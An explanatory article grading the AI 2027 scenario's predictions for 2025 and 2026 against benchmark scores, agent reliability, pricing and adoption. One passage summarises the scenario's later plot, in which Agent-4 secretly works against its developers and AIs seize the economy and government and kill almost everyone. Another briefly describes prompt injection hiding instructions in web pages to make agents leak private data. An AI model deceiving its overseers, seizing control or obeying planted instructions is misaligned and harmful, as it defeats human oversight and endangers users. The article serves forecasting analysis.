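# AI 2027's predictions for 2025 and 2026 compared with what happened

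## What AI 2027 predicted for 2025 and 2026

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month scenario of how artificial intelligence might develop from mid-2025 onward. In it, AI systems take over first the coding and then the rest of the research at the company that builds them. By December 2027 that company has superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario on 3 April 2025. Five of its chapters cover the time up to the end of 2026, and they contain enough dates and numbers to be checked against events.

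### Who wrote it, and how

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, worked at OpenAI until mid-2024 and then founded the AI Futures Project. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published a shorter scenario called "What 2026 Looks Like", in which he predicted American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting program. Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, which advises American policymakers. Romeo Dean, a computer science student at Harvard, produced the forecasts of computing power and security. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, rewrote the drafts to make them readable. In his post *Introducing AI 2027*, he disclaimed any credit for the forecast itself.

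The work took more than a year. Lifland recalled in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that he wrote a first draft in early 2024. The team asked what would happen next and wrote the period up to mid-2025, then did the same for each later period until they reached an ending. They threw the draft away and started again many times. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) also lists about 25 tabletop exercises (wargames) and comments from over 100 people among its inputs. For the near-term numbers, the team mostly extended existing trends.

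AI 2027's website says "Our goal is predictive accuracy", while the foreword to the PDF version says "much of this is guesswork". Both statements fit Lifland's account in the AXRP interview. On the most important points, such as the speed of AI development and the degree of government involvement, AI 2027 describes roughly what its authors thought most likely. The story also needed many specific details, and they knew that most of these were individually improbable, so a wrong plot detail counts for less than a wrong trend.

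### The most likely year and the median year

AI 2027 treated 2027 as the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is the mode of the forecast. The median, the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI will have arrived, can be years later, so anyone who knows only the title will probably misunderstand the forecast.

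Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, and spreads the other 48% thinly over later years. The mode is 2027 because it is the most likely single year, even though the forecaster gives AGI only a 25% chance of arriving by the end of it. That cumulative chance rises to 40% by the end of 2028 and passes 50% during 2029, so the median is 2029.

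Kokotajlo, Lifland and Alexander would not have been surprised if events had run somewhat behind the scenario. At publication, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gave these figures in January 2026 to correct newspapers that had implied the group was confident of 2027. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the writing began, but it later moved back, and changing the scenario's dates to match would have meant a great deal of rewriting. Alexander suggested in Astral Codex Ten that readers treat the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", faster than about four in five of the futures he thought possible.

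### The five chapters

The mid-2025 chapter, "Stumbling Agents", describes AI agents, which use tools such as a browser or a code editor to carry out tasks with many steps. Companies advertise them as personal assistants that can order a burrito or add up a month's expenses, but few people use them. Coding agents do better, out of public view. They take instructions through workplace chat programs, make substantial changes to code on their own, and sometimes save their users hours or days. Agents still often bungle tasks, and the best ones cost hundreds of dollars a month. In footnotes, AI 2027 forecasts scores on two benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. It forecasts 65% on OSWorld, which tests basic computer use, compared with 38% for OpenAI's existing Operator agent and about 70% for a skilled non-expert human. It forecasts 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a collection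 of real bugs for models to fix.

"The World's Most Expensive AI", set in late 2025, introduces OpenBrain, a fictional company that stands for whichever American AI company is in the lead. Its rivals are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain is building a network of data centers that already has the computing capacity of 2.5 million Nvidia H100s, the standard AI chip of 2024. The network has cost $100 billion so far and draws 2 gigawatts of power. GPT-4 took 2×10²⁵ FLOP (arithmetic operations) to train. OpenBrain's public model, Agent-0, took 10²⁷, and the new data centers will be able to train a model with 10²⁸ in 150 days.

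These numbers are consistent. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 2.5 million of them could in theory perform 3.2×10²⁸ in 150 days. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, one of the scenario's supplements, assumes that a company gets about 30% of the theoretical maximum from its chips, which leaves 10²⁸ if OpenBrain uses the whole network for training. Dean's figure for Agent-1, the model OpenBrain is training in this chapter, is 4×10²⁷, because he expects the company to spend only 40% of its computing power on training runs. He also has that run last until February 2026, whereas in the main text OpenBrain finishes training Agent-1 in late 2025. *AI 2027* adds that "finishes" no longer means much for models under constant revision.

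Agent-1 is "great at helping with AI research", and the plot depends on that ability. In "Coding Automation", the early-2026 chapter, OpenBrain uses Agent-1 internally and improves its algorithms 50% faster than it could without AI. AI 2027 calls this an AI research progress multiplier of 1.5, meaning that a week of work with AI yields as much progress as a week and a half without it. As the AI Futures Project defines it, the multiplier covers everything that goes into better algorithms, including the wait for experiments to finish, so a tool that only doubles the speed of writing code would raise it to well below 2. The multiplier excludes progress from using more computing power, which AI 2027 assumes is about half of the total, so a multiplier of 1.5 speeds up AI progress as a whole by roughly a quarter.

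Meanwhile several competitors' public models catch up with Agent-0, including an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-1, which AI 2027 compares to a "scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management". It solves well-defined coding problems very quickly but fails at simple long tasks, such as beating a video game it has not played before. A footnote gives its scores as 80% on OSWorld, 85% on Cybench (a benchmark of hacking tasks), and 1.3 on RE-Bench, a score that matches top human experts given eight hours for an AI research engineering task.

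In the scenario's "China Wakes Up" section, set in mid-2026, China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, and its leading AI company, the fictional DeepCent, is about six months behind OpenBrain's best models. China's leader begins to nationalize AI research. Chinese companies start to pool their findings, over 80% of China's new AI chips go to a giant data center beside the Tianwan nuclear plant, and the intelligence services plan to steal OpenBrain's model. OpenBrain has raised its security to the third of five levels on a RAND scale, which is enough to stop top criminal groups but not a determined state.

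In the last chapter set in 2026, "AI Takes Some Jobs", OpenBrain releases Agent-1-mini, which costs a tenth as much as Agent-1. The stock market has risen 30% over the year. Junior software engineers struggle to find work, while people who can manage teams of AIs do very well. In Washington, 10,000 people march against AI. The Department of Defense quietly begins contracting directly with OpenBrain.

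### The claims that events can confirm or refute

Most of AI 2027's numbers are in its footnotes, including benchmark scores, spending and the size of OpenBrain's data centers. The worldwide totals are in Dean's supplement. A few more figures are easiest to find in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), which restates the predictions before scoring them.

| Due | Claim | Where it stands |
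|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Personal-assistant agents on sale but not in wide use; best performance costs hundreds of dollars a month | Main text |
| Mid-2025 | 65% on OSWorld; 85% on SWE-bench Verified | Footnotes |
| June 2025 | Leading AI company worth $500 billion | 2026 grading |
| Late 2025 | American rivals 3–9 months behind the leader | Main text |
| Late 2025 | Largest public training run of 10²⁷ FLOP; capacity for 10²⁸ under construction | Main text |
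| Late 2025 | Leader's data centers: 2.5 million H100-equivalents, $100 billion, 2 gigawatts | Footnote |
| End of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents worldwide | Supplement |
| End of 2025 | AI companies' revenue triples in a year; data center spending doubles to $400 billion a year | Footnote |
| End of 2025 | Leader worth $1 trillion | Footnote |
| End of 2025 | Leader's annualized revenue of $18 billion | 2026 grading |
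| Early 2026 | AI research progress multiplier of 1.5 | Main text |
| Early 2026 | Public models, one of them open-weight, match Agent-0; Agent-1 comes out | Main text |
| Early 2026 | 80% on OSWorld; 85% on Cybench; 1.3 on RE-Bench | Footnote |
| Mid-2026 | China has 12% of AI computing power and trails by about six months | Main text |
| Mid-2026 | China begins to nationalize AI research and concentrates its chips at one site | Main text |
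| Mid-2026 | Leader's security at RAND's level 3 | Main text |
| Late 2026 | A model ten times cheaper than Agent-1 | Main text |
| Late 2026 | Stocks up 30% in the year; turmoil for junior programmers; 10,000-person protest; direct Pentagon contracts | Main text |
| End of 2026 | 40 million H100-equivalents worldwide; data center spending of $600 billion a year | Supplement |
| 2026 | Leader's annualized revenue of $55 billion; valuation of $2.5 trillion | 2026 grading |
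| End of 2026 | AI research progress multiplier of 1.9 | 2026 grading |
| End of 2026 | AI completes coding tasks of about three work weeks, 80% of the time | 2026 grading |

Annualized revenue is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so for a growing company it exceeds revenue for the calendar year. Dean forecast calendar-year revenue of $14 billion for 2025 and $45 billion for 2026, which is compatible with the higher annualized figures in the table. The time horizon in the last row is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The three-week figure comes from a typical path among those in AI 2027's timelines model where AI takes over coding in March 2027.

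### What the early claims lead up to

In January 2027 OpenBrain is training Agent-2, which triples the pace of its algorithmic progress. Chinese spies steal the model in February. In March its successor, Agent-3, becomes a superhuman coder, able to do the work of an AI company's best coding engineer faster and more cheaply. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it. The multiplier on algorithmic progress rises from 4 in March to 10 in June and 50 in September, when Agent-4 surpasses every human at AI research. Superintelligence follows in December. By then staff have found signs that Agent-4 is working against them, and a committee of officials and executives has to decide whether to slow down when DeepCent is only two months behind. If the committee decides not to, the AIs come to effectively run the economy and the government, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone with a bioweapon. In the other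 ending, the company takes a few months to switch to a safer design, and its AIs turn out to be aligned with what people want.

In a note at the end of the 2026 chapters, the AI Futures Project called its forecast through 2026 "substantially more grounded than what follows". Up to that point, AI 2027 mostly extends steady trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. From 2027 on, AI speeds up AI research enough to make progress faster than those trends, which the AI Futures Project found much harder to predict. It estimated that going from AI that can mostly do a research engineer's job to AI that exceeds all humans at all tasks would take one year, but thought this could plausibly happen about five times slower or faster. Most of the claims in the table therefore test whether the earlier trends continued. The main exception is the progress multiplier, which measures how much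 AI is speeding up AI research in the early stages.

### Measuring the pace of progress

For predictions with numbers, the AI Futures Project measures how fast real progress is relative to the scenario and calls this the pace of progress. A pace of 1 is on schedule, and 2 is twice as fast. For example, if the scenario reached some level six months after publication and real models reached it after eight, the pace would be 6/8, or 0.75. If real models have not reached that level yet, one can instead look up when the scenario reached their current level. If they are at the scenario's six-month level after twelve months, the pace is 0.5.

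The pace compares times, which makes it harsher than the scores suggest at a glance. If a benchmark score starts at 60%, is forecast to reach 80% by a certain date, and actually reaches 70%, models have made only half of the predicted gain. Their pace is then 0.5 if the predicted path was a straight line. The result also depends on the starting value, which is itself an estimate for something as hard to measure as the progress multiplier. Claims that are simply true or false, such as the nationalization of Chinese research, have no pace, so the authors judged them in words. For the numerical claims, the AI Futures Project (2026) most recently estimated that real progress was at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's speed.

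The comparison covers events up to early December 2026. Predictions for the end of the year, such as the 30% rise in the stock market, could still come true in the few weeks left.

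## Benchmark targets for mid-2025 and early 2026

AI 2027 predicts five benchmark scores, two for mid-2025 and three for early 2026. Models reached the predicted 85% on Cybench, a test of hacking, on time. They reached the mid-2025 score for computer use about a month late and the one for fixing bugs most of a year late. In early 2026 they came close to the next computer-use score. The published results are too patchy to settle whether models met the fifth target, which is for AI research engineering.

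### What the four benchmarks test

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems that users reported in real Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. For each problem, the model receives the project's code and the report and has to write a fix that passes the project's tests. The score is the percentage of problems solved. The benchmark is called "Verified" because OpenAI had people check the problems and remove faulty ones.

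OSWorld, which tests basic computer use, has 361 tasks, according to the research group Epoch AI. Most are simple, such as adding page numbers to a document. The score is again a percentage.

Cybench has 40 tasks from professional "capture the flag" contests, in which hackers break into deliberately vulnerable programs to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. The first human team to solve each task took from 2 minutes to 25 hours, according to *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*. The scores below are for models that did each task without guidance on the intermediate steps. Kokotajlo and colleagues equated a score of 85% with matching top professional teams on tasks that take those teams four hours.

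RE-Bench comes from METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. It has seven open-ended machine learning problems, such as making a piece of graphics-chip code run faster. These have no single right answer, so METR scores how much the model improves on the code it starts with. A score of 0 matches the starting code, 1 matches a strong solution by human experts, and the final score is the average over the tasks. A model can score above 1, and Epoch AI puts the maximum at about 1.82.

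The target of 1.3 is demanding. In *RE-Bench*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts, and only 24% of the attempts matched or beat the reference solution. The best AI agents at the time scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours, but the experts gained more from extra time and were narrowly ahead after eight hours.

### Due dates and scores

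The numbers in AI 2027, published in April 2025, refer to the end of each period, as one of the scenario's co-authors explained in a comment on *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025), a reader's check from that July. Mid-2025 ended with August, and early 2026 ended with April.

| Benchmark | Target | Due | Score near the due date | End of 2025 | Models passed the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
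| SWE-bench Verified | 85% | End of August 2025 | 74.5% (Claude Opus 4.1, August 2025) | 80.9% | By about June 2026 |
| OSWorld | 65% | End of August 2025 | 60% (4 August 2025) | 72.6% | By 3 October 2025 |
| OSWorld | 80% | End of April 2026 | 75.0% (GPT-5.4, March 2026) | 72.6% | Date unclear |
| Cybench | 85% | End of April 2026 | 100% (Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026) | 82% | By April 2026 |
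| RE-Bench | 1.3 | End of April 2026 | No comparable score | 1.13 (Gemini 3 Pro) | Unclear |

The Cybench result is the simplest. AI World's *Cybench, a yardstick AI outgrew* (2026) reports scores rising from 12.5% for GPT-4o in 2024 to the 60s, 70s and 90s for successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Claude Mythos Preview then reportedly solved every task at the first attempt. Companies reported most of these results themselves, and they do not always run the full set of tasks. But with a score of 100%, such differences would have to be large to change the verdict.

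Progress on RE-Bench was on schedule up to the last available score. The best score at the end of 2024 was 0.61. A straight line from there to the target of 1.3 at the end of April 2026 passes through 1.13 at the end of 2025, which is what Gemini 3 Pro scored. That result covers only five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thought that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better if someone had tested them.

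There are no comparable scores after that. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, a dataset built from METR's records, lists success rates of 62% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97% for Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. These figures count each run only as a success or a failure. Opus 4.6 therefore cleared the bar almost every time, but the figures don't include the margin, so nobody can tell from them whether it scored 1.3. The jump is large enough that models plausibly reached the target around the due date.

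Even a clear score of 1.3 on RE-Bench would be weak evidence that AI can automate AI research. Epoch AI points out that the benchmark's tasks are "clean" in that they give good feedback and involve little work in parallel, whereas real research can involve millions of lines of code.

### OSWorld and its replacement

In mid-July 2025 the first OSWorld target looked far off. The best score had risen only from 38% to 45%, and *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* suggested that the scenario's milestones might take twice as long as planned. Less than three weeks later the best score was 60%, according to a comment quoted in *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027*. Benchmark scores often jump when a new model comes out, so progress can look very different just before and just after a release.

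Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62% on 29 September. On 3 October, Agent S3, a system that the company Simular built around GPT-5, scored 70%. Models took about six months instead of five to pass 65%, so they progressed roughly 0.8 times as fast as predicted. Agent S3 made ten attempts at each task and chose among them, so the date would be later if only single attempts counted.

AI 2027 referred to the original OSWorld, but the autumn scores come from OSWorld-Verified, which had replaced it mainly to fix bugs. One reader had complained that the original graded tasks on live websites as if the sites never changed, so it could mark correct work as wrong and might keep scores from rising much above 70%.

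Passing 65% on the new version would mean little if it were much easier than the original. Of the two models with scores on both versions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 28% on the original to 36% on the new one, while OpenAI's Operator fell from 38% to 31%. The better of the two scores barely changed, from 38% to 36%, and skilled people get around 70% on either version, so *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) treated the two versions as interchangeable. One critic in the comments had estimated that the best systems would get only about 56% on the original, far short of the prediction. After seeing that scores had moved both ways, the critic withdrew the claim that progress was obviously slower than predicted.

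Two models are a small sample, and the switch could shift scores by a few points in either direction. But it can hardly explain a rise of more than 30 points in six months, so "slightly late" is still the best verdict on the first target.

The second target, 80% by the end of April 2026, is harder to judge. At the end of 2025, midway between the two due dates, the best score was 72.6%, almost exactly halfway between the two targets, so models had made up the delay. In March 2026 OpenAI reported a score of 75.0% for GPT-5.4, up from 47.3% for GPT-5.2, according to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project (2026) blog. That left five points to gain in less than two months. Around June, a reader who follows 53 of the scenario's claims still described 80% as a target to watch. Models have improved a great deal since then and have very likely passed 80% by now, though probably after April.

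### How large was the miss on SWE-bench Verified?

*AI 2027 Tracker*, an April 2026 review by the same reader, had called SWE-bench the clearest example of a capability arriving later than predicted. The AI Futures Project counted Claude Opus 4.1's 74.5% as the best score at the end of August 2025. GPT-5, also released that month, scored 74.9%, but the difference is too small to matter. Both were about ten points short of the 85% target.

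How bad the miss is depends on the starting score. AI 2027 did not say what it took to be the best score at publication, and readers have measured the miss in three ways.

| Comparison | Starting score | Score by end of August 2025 | Share of the predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the AI Futures Project's own baseline | 72% | 74.5% | 19% |
| From the public leaderboard | 64% | 74.5% | 50% |
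| Parallel attempts at both ends | 70.3% | 80.2% | 67% |

The 72% matches the score of OpenAI's o3, which Epoch AI gives as 71.7%. An increase from 72% to 85% would be 13 points, or 65 of the 500 problems. The actual increase was 2.5 points, or about 12 problems.

The best scores on the public leaderboard in April 2025 were lower, between 62% and 65%, because it did not include every result that companies had announced. Starting from 64%, the predicted gain was 21 points and the actual gain was 10.5. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* used a baseline of this kind.

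The last comparison uses the scores Anthropic published separately for parallel attempts. The model tries each problem several times, and a second model scores the attempts and chooses one to submit. The problem counts as solved only if the chosen attempt is right, which is stricter than counting it if any attempt is right. With this method, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 70.3% in February 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 80.2% in May, a gain of 9.9 points out of 14.7.

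Readers of *Checking in on AI-2027* disagreed about whether such scores should count. The post counted them, arguing that a benchmark measures what a system can do regardless of cost, and that no amount of money could have produced these results before 2025. It credited Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 82% in late September and concluded that AI 2027 was behind by "weeks, not months". A critic replied that nobody outside Anthropic knew how many attempts the company had made, and that it had used up to 256 on another test. The scoring model might also work only on projects like those in the benchmark. The gain from 80.2% to 82% had taken four months, so at that rate 85% was more than half a year away.

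The fairest way to grade the forecast is to measure progress from 72%. Its authors have since said that this was their starting point, and o3's score was already public when they published. Starting from 64% would credit them with eight percentage points of progress that had already happened. The AI Futures Project also grades the forecast using 72% and 74.5%, and describes progress on this benchmark as "surprisingly slow". The result is 19% of the predicted pace, far below the roughly 65% it found for its 2025 predictions as a whole.

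The comparison with parallel attempts is still a useful check on what AI systems could do, because it applies the same method to the starting and final scores. Whether to allow parallel attempts also matters more than the choice of baseline. If the starting score is 72% but the final score is 80.2%, models made 63% of the predicted gain. They missed the target on all of these measures.

The 19% figure also exaggerates the delay if treated as a lasting rate, because it rests on a dozen problems and a single date. By the end of 2025 the best score was 80.9%, which a straight line from 72% to 85% would have reached in mid-July, so progress was about 0.4 times as fast as predicted. The reader behind *AI 2027 Tracker* wrote around June 2026 that companies' own results had plausibly passed the 85% target, some 10 to 12 months late. If models needed at most 14 months to make the gain *AI 2027* expected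 in five, progress was at least 0.35 times as fast as predicted.

### Why 85% looked reasonable

The target extended an existing trend. Comments on *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* list the single-attempt scores of Anthropic's Sonnet models as 33.4% in June 2024, 49.0% in October, 62.3% in February 2025 and 72.7% in May. The scores rose steadily by about 3.5 points a month, and three more months at that rate would have given roughly 83% at the end of August. Only the last score came after AI 2027, so the trend was already visible when the forecast was written, but progress slowed almost immediately afterward. The median forecaster in a survey by AI Digest, a group that publishes explainers on AI, made a similar mistake and expected 88% by the end of the year.

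A percentage score cannot keep rising at the same rate, because it is capped at 100% and the hardest problems are usually solved last. SWE-bench Verified also contains faulty problems, even though its problems were checked. Epoch AI cites analyses that put the error rate between 5% and 10%, so even a perfect programmer might score only 90–95%. In Epoch AI's own runs of many models, at least one model solved 87% of the problems when their results were combined. AI 2027 predicted that a single model would do almost as well by August 2025 as all of those models did together.

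Epoch AI doubts that faulty problems alone explain why scores stopped near 80% in 2025, and later results support that view. If companies' models did pass 85% in 2026, the faults did not make that score impossible, and some of the remaining problems were hard for 2025 models.

Contamination works in the opposite direction. SWE-bench's problems and solutions are public, and it dates from October 2023, before the training data of most recent models ends, so a model may have seen the fix it is supposed to invent. "The SWE-Bench Illusion" argues that models partly remember solutions instead of working them out. A reader who cited that paper also noted that the best score on SWE-bench-Live, an alternative built from GitHub tasks, was only 19% in summer 2025. That score was lower partly because the results did not include reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering,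 so the gap between the two benchmarks is a poor measure of how much contamination matters.

Companies also tune their models for this benchmark. Anthropic often lists it first when it announces a model, and Epoch AI mentions that some people's job is to raise the score. Scores depend on the software around the model too. Readers of *Checking in on AI-2027* noticed that the official leaderboard, which gives every model similar tools, had stayed at about 75% since June 2025, while companies using their own setups reported higher scores.

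Faulty problems lower scores, while contamination and tuning raise them, and nobody has a good estimate of the net effect. Contamination can't explain why models fell short of the predicted scores, since it would only have helped them. But it does make a difference of a few points near the top of the scale a poor guide to how well a model would fix a bug in a project it has never seen.

The miss is therefore stronger evidence about the forecast than about the models' ability. By the end of 2025, scores on the other three benchmarks had all caught up with or overtaken a straight line to their targets, and METR's time horizon for coding tasks was also much closer to schedule. If AI in general had been improving at a fifth of the predicted rate, these measures should have fallen well behind too.

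The AI Futures Project no longer counts the miss in its overall estimate. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, its August 2026 regrading, removed the mid-2025 benchmark predictions along with other old ones. This change may explain part of the estimate's rise from about 65% of the scenario's pace to 70–90%.

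## Personal-assistant agents and their reliability

AI 2027 predicted that the agents of mid-2025 would be personal assistants that asked before buying anything. They would be expensive, unreliable and little used, but many companies would still find uses for them. All six claims were at least roughly right in 2025, but they were easy to get right because most of them described products and prices that already existed in April 2025.

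### Shopping and spreadsheets

ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released on 17 July 2025, best fits the description. It works on its own virtual computer, with a web browser and a command line. It combines two earlier OpenAI products: Operator, which could click and type on websites, and deep research, which analyzed and summarized information. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) includes the sample request "plan and buy ingredients to make Japanese breakfast for four", along with others that involve slide decks and updating spreadsheets with new financial data. An animation at the top of the post shows the agent booking a trip on Expedia, which the AI Futures Project considered similar enough to AI 2027's example of ordering a burrito on DoorDash.

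In October 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* noted that agents could make purchases on Shopify and Etsy but not yet on DoorDash. This hardly counts against the scenario, which mentioned ordering a burrito on DoorDash only as an example of what advertisements would promise.

ChatGPT agent also asks for permission before it buys something, as predicted. It requires the user to watch while it sends an email, and OpenAI trained it to refuse bank transfers. The *ChatGPT Agent* entry in the AI Agent Index, an MIT catalog of agents, confirms that the user has to approve a checkout. In some other cases, the agent can continue if the user doesn't answer its questions.

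A footnote in AI 2027 goes further, predicting that most people will at first be reluctant to let agents buy things unsupervised, but will let them make small purchases automatically "over the next few years" as the agents become more reliable. The prediction isn't due yet, and reliability may not be enough. OpenAI also worried about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page to trick the agent into doing something harmful, such as handing over private data. Even an agent that makes no mistakes in ordinary use could still be tricked this way, so companies may keep the confirmation step for longer than the footnote implies.

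### Did the best agents cost hundreds of dollars a month?

The claim about prices is only partly right. Kokotajlo and colleagues cited OpenAI's Pro plan at $200 a month and the coding agent Devin at $500 in support. ChatGPT agent did come with the Pro plan, but VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer* reported that subscribers to the $20 Plus and $30 Team plans would get it a few days later.

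Pro subscribers, who paid $200 a month, got 400 agent messages a month, and Plus subscribers, who paid $20, got 40, so both paid 50 cents a message. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent*, only messages that start a task count toward the limit, so the agent's follow-up questions don't use it up. Even so, 40 tasks a month is little more than one a day. The Plus plan was enough to try OpenAI's best consumer agent, but using it for every small errand required the Pro plan or extra credits.

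### Tests of reliability in 2025

AI 2027 described agents as "impressive in theory (and in cherry-picked examples), but in practice unreliable". Two tests of ChatGPT agent show how large that gap could be. In OpenAI's own test of professional tasks, such as building a loan repayment schedule or comparing urgent care providers, experts judged its work at least as good as a skilled human's in roughly half the cases. In an outside test on freelance projects, it succeeded 1.3% of the time.

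*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes the outside test, which the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, built with the data company Scale AI. The researchers gathered 240 projects, mostly by buying samples of past work from freelancers on Upwork. The projects cover 23 kinds of work, including architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. Each includes the client's brief, the files needed for the job and a professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

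In Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, agents received the same brief and files as the professional and could use up to $30 of computing per project. Three evaluators compared each result with the professional's work. The agent passed if a majority thought that its work met the brief at least as well and that a reasonable client would accept it. The evaluators agreed 94% of the time, so a few harsh judges don't explain the low scores.

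ChatGPT agent passed three projects. A rival, Manus, did best, passing six, or 2.5%. Those six were worth $1,720, out of about $144,000 for the whole set. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 scored 2.1%, GPT-5 scored 1.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.8%. GPT-5 did slightly worse using a screen and mouse, as AI 2027's assistants do, than typing commands.

AI 2027 also predicted that people would share funny stories about bungled tasks on Twitter. Nobody can easily count those, but the evaluators recorded plenty of suitable material:

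- Agents delivered videos 8 seconds long when the client had asked for 8 minutes.
- They drew floor plans that did not match the client's sketches.
- They made pictures of a house that looked different from each angle.

About 36% of the deliveries were incomplete, and 18% had technical faults such as corrupt or empty files. Many agents could not check their own work, especially when that meant looking at a 3D model or playing a game.

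The results of the two tests can both be right. OpenAI's examples mainly involve text and numbers, and Mazeika and colleagues also found that agents did well at writing reports and coding interactive charts. Their benchmark deliberately includes a lot of design, audio and video, which earlier benchmarks had neglected. OpenAI also chose and graded its own tasks.

Neither test matches AI 2027's examples well. Adding up a month's expenses is much easier than an 11-hour architecture project, so an agent could fail nearly every freelance job and still be a decent assistant. Tests of everyday computer work are more relevant. On 912 spreadsheet-editing problems, ChatGPT agent scored 45.5%, compared with 20.0% for Microsoft's Copilot in Excel and 71.3% for people. On OSWorld, the best score in early August was 60%. An assistant that fails two out of five simple tasks is unreliable, so this claim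 was correct even for easy work.

### Progress by autumn 2026

The success rate on freelance projects rose quickly from a very low level. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 4.2%. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. An earlier figure for Fable 5 was 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that this figure covered only 218 of the 240 projects because the US government restricted access to the model before the testers could finish.

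Better models account for only part of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8%, since the testers also improved the conditions. Each agent in the July 2026 results had up to 24 hours per project and could use over 30 professional applications. A second agent criticized each draft until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The budget rose from $30 to $50 per project, and to $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. None of the 2025 agents has a score under the new conditions, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the models. But the tests of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 differed only in model and budget, and one scored almost twice as high as the other.

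These budgets support AI 2027's remark that with agents "you get what you pay for". They also show why a success rate of 15.8% is of limited use to a client. If an attempt costs $100, each acceptable project costs about $630 in computing, the freelancers' average charge, and somebody still has to find the one good result in every six.

Checking an agent's work has become harder since 2025, when failures such as an empty file or an 8-second video were obvious. One project asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture that it had made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A client who judged by the picture alone would have accepted the work. The AI judge that the Center for AI Safety tried in place of its human evaluators was also too lenient, passing 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when people had passed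 6.3%.

Project length did not help predict failure either, since models passed about as often on projects that had taken professionals a long time as on short ones. They could finish some coding and digital art in minutes, but could not transcribe music, which is quick for a skilled person. Users therefore can't count on an agent to succeed just because a job is small.

Results for office work are more favorable. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI on work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly and graded it by the standards they apply to people. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The models had to find the relevant background and use the right tools themselves. In October the two best, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of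 the grading criteria on average. A senior researcher at Epoch AI had earlier tried to automate his own job, and the AI had failed every task.

Meeting 65% of the criteria is different from finishing 65% of the tasks, because a report that misses a third of its requirements still needs someone to fix it. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on a test of six newer models, none of which met the standard for an employee. The eleven tasks are a small sample from one research group, and they provide little evidence about booking travel or ordering food. Still, the result fits AI 2027's description of a scatterbrained employee who needs careful management.

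Higher scores would not settle the matter either. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the freelance benchmark and two similar ones, and expected progress on them to accompany real usefulness. But the benchmarks' tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained, whereas most jobs include working out what the task is. The freelance benchmark also excludes work that involves talking to the client or being part of a team.

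### How many people used them?

The evidence on how widely agents were used is much weaker. The AI Futures Project and *Checking in on AI-2027* both concluded that agents had not come into wide use in 2025, but neither gave a figure. AI 2027 did not define "widespread usage", so there was no threshold to compare a figure with.

Shopping is a useful test because the scenario's assistants were supposed to buy things. In September 2025 OpenAI let Americans buy from Etsy sellers inside ChatGPT, according to State of AI's *Agentic commerce*. The software company Salesforce attributed $262 billion of online sales in that year's holiday season, about 20% of the world total, to the influence of AI and agents. That figure includes sales where AI only helped the shopper decide. Someone who asks a chatbot for gift ideas and then buys the gift in the usual way has not used an agent in AI 2027's sense.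 Purchases that agents completed themselves were "still a sliver of transactions". That phrase is imprecise, but the prediction of limited use seems to have held for shopping beyond mid-2025.

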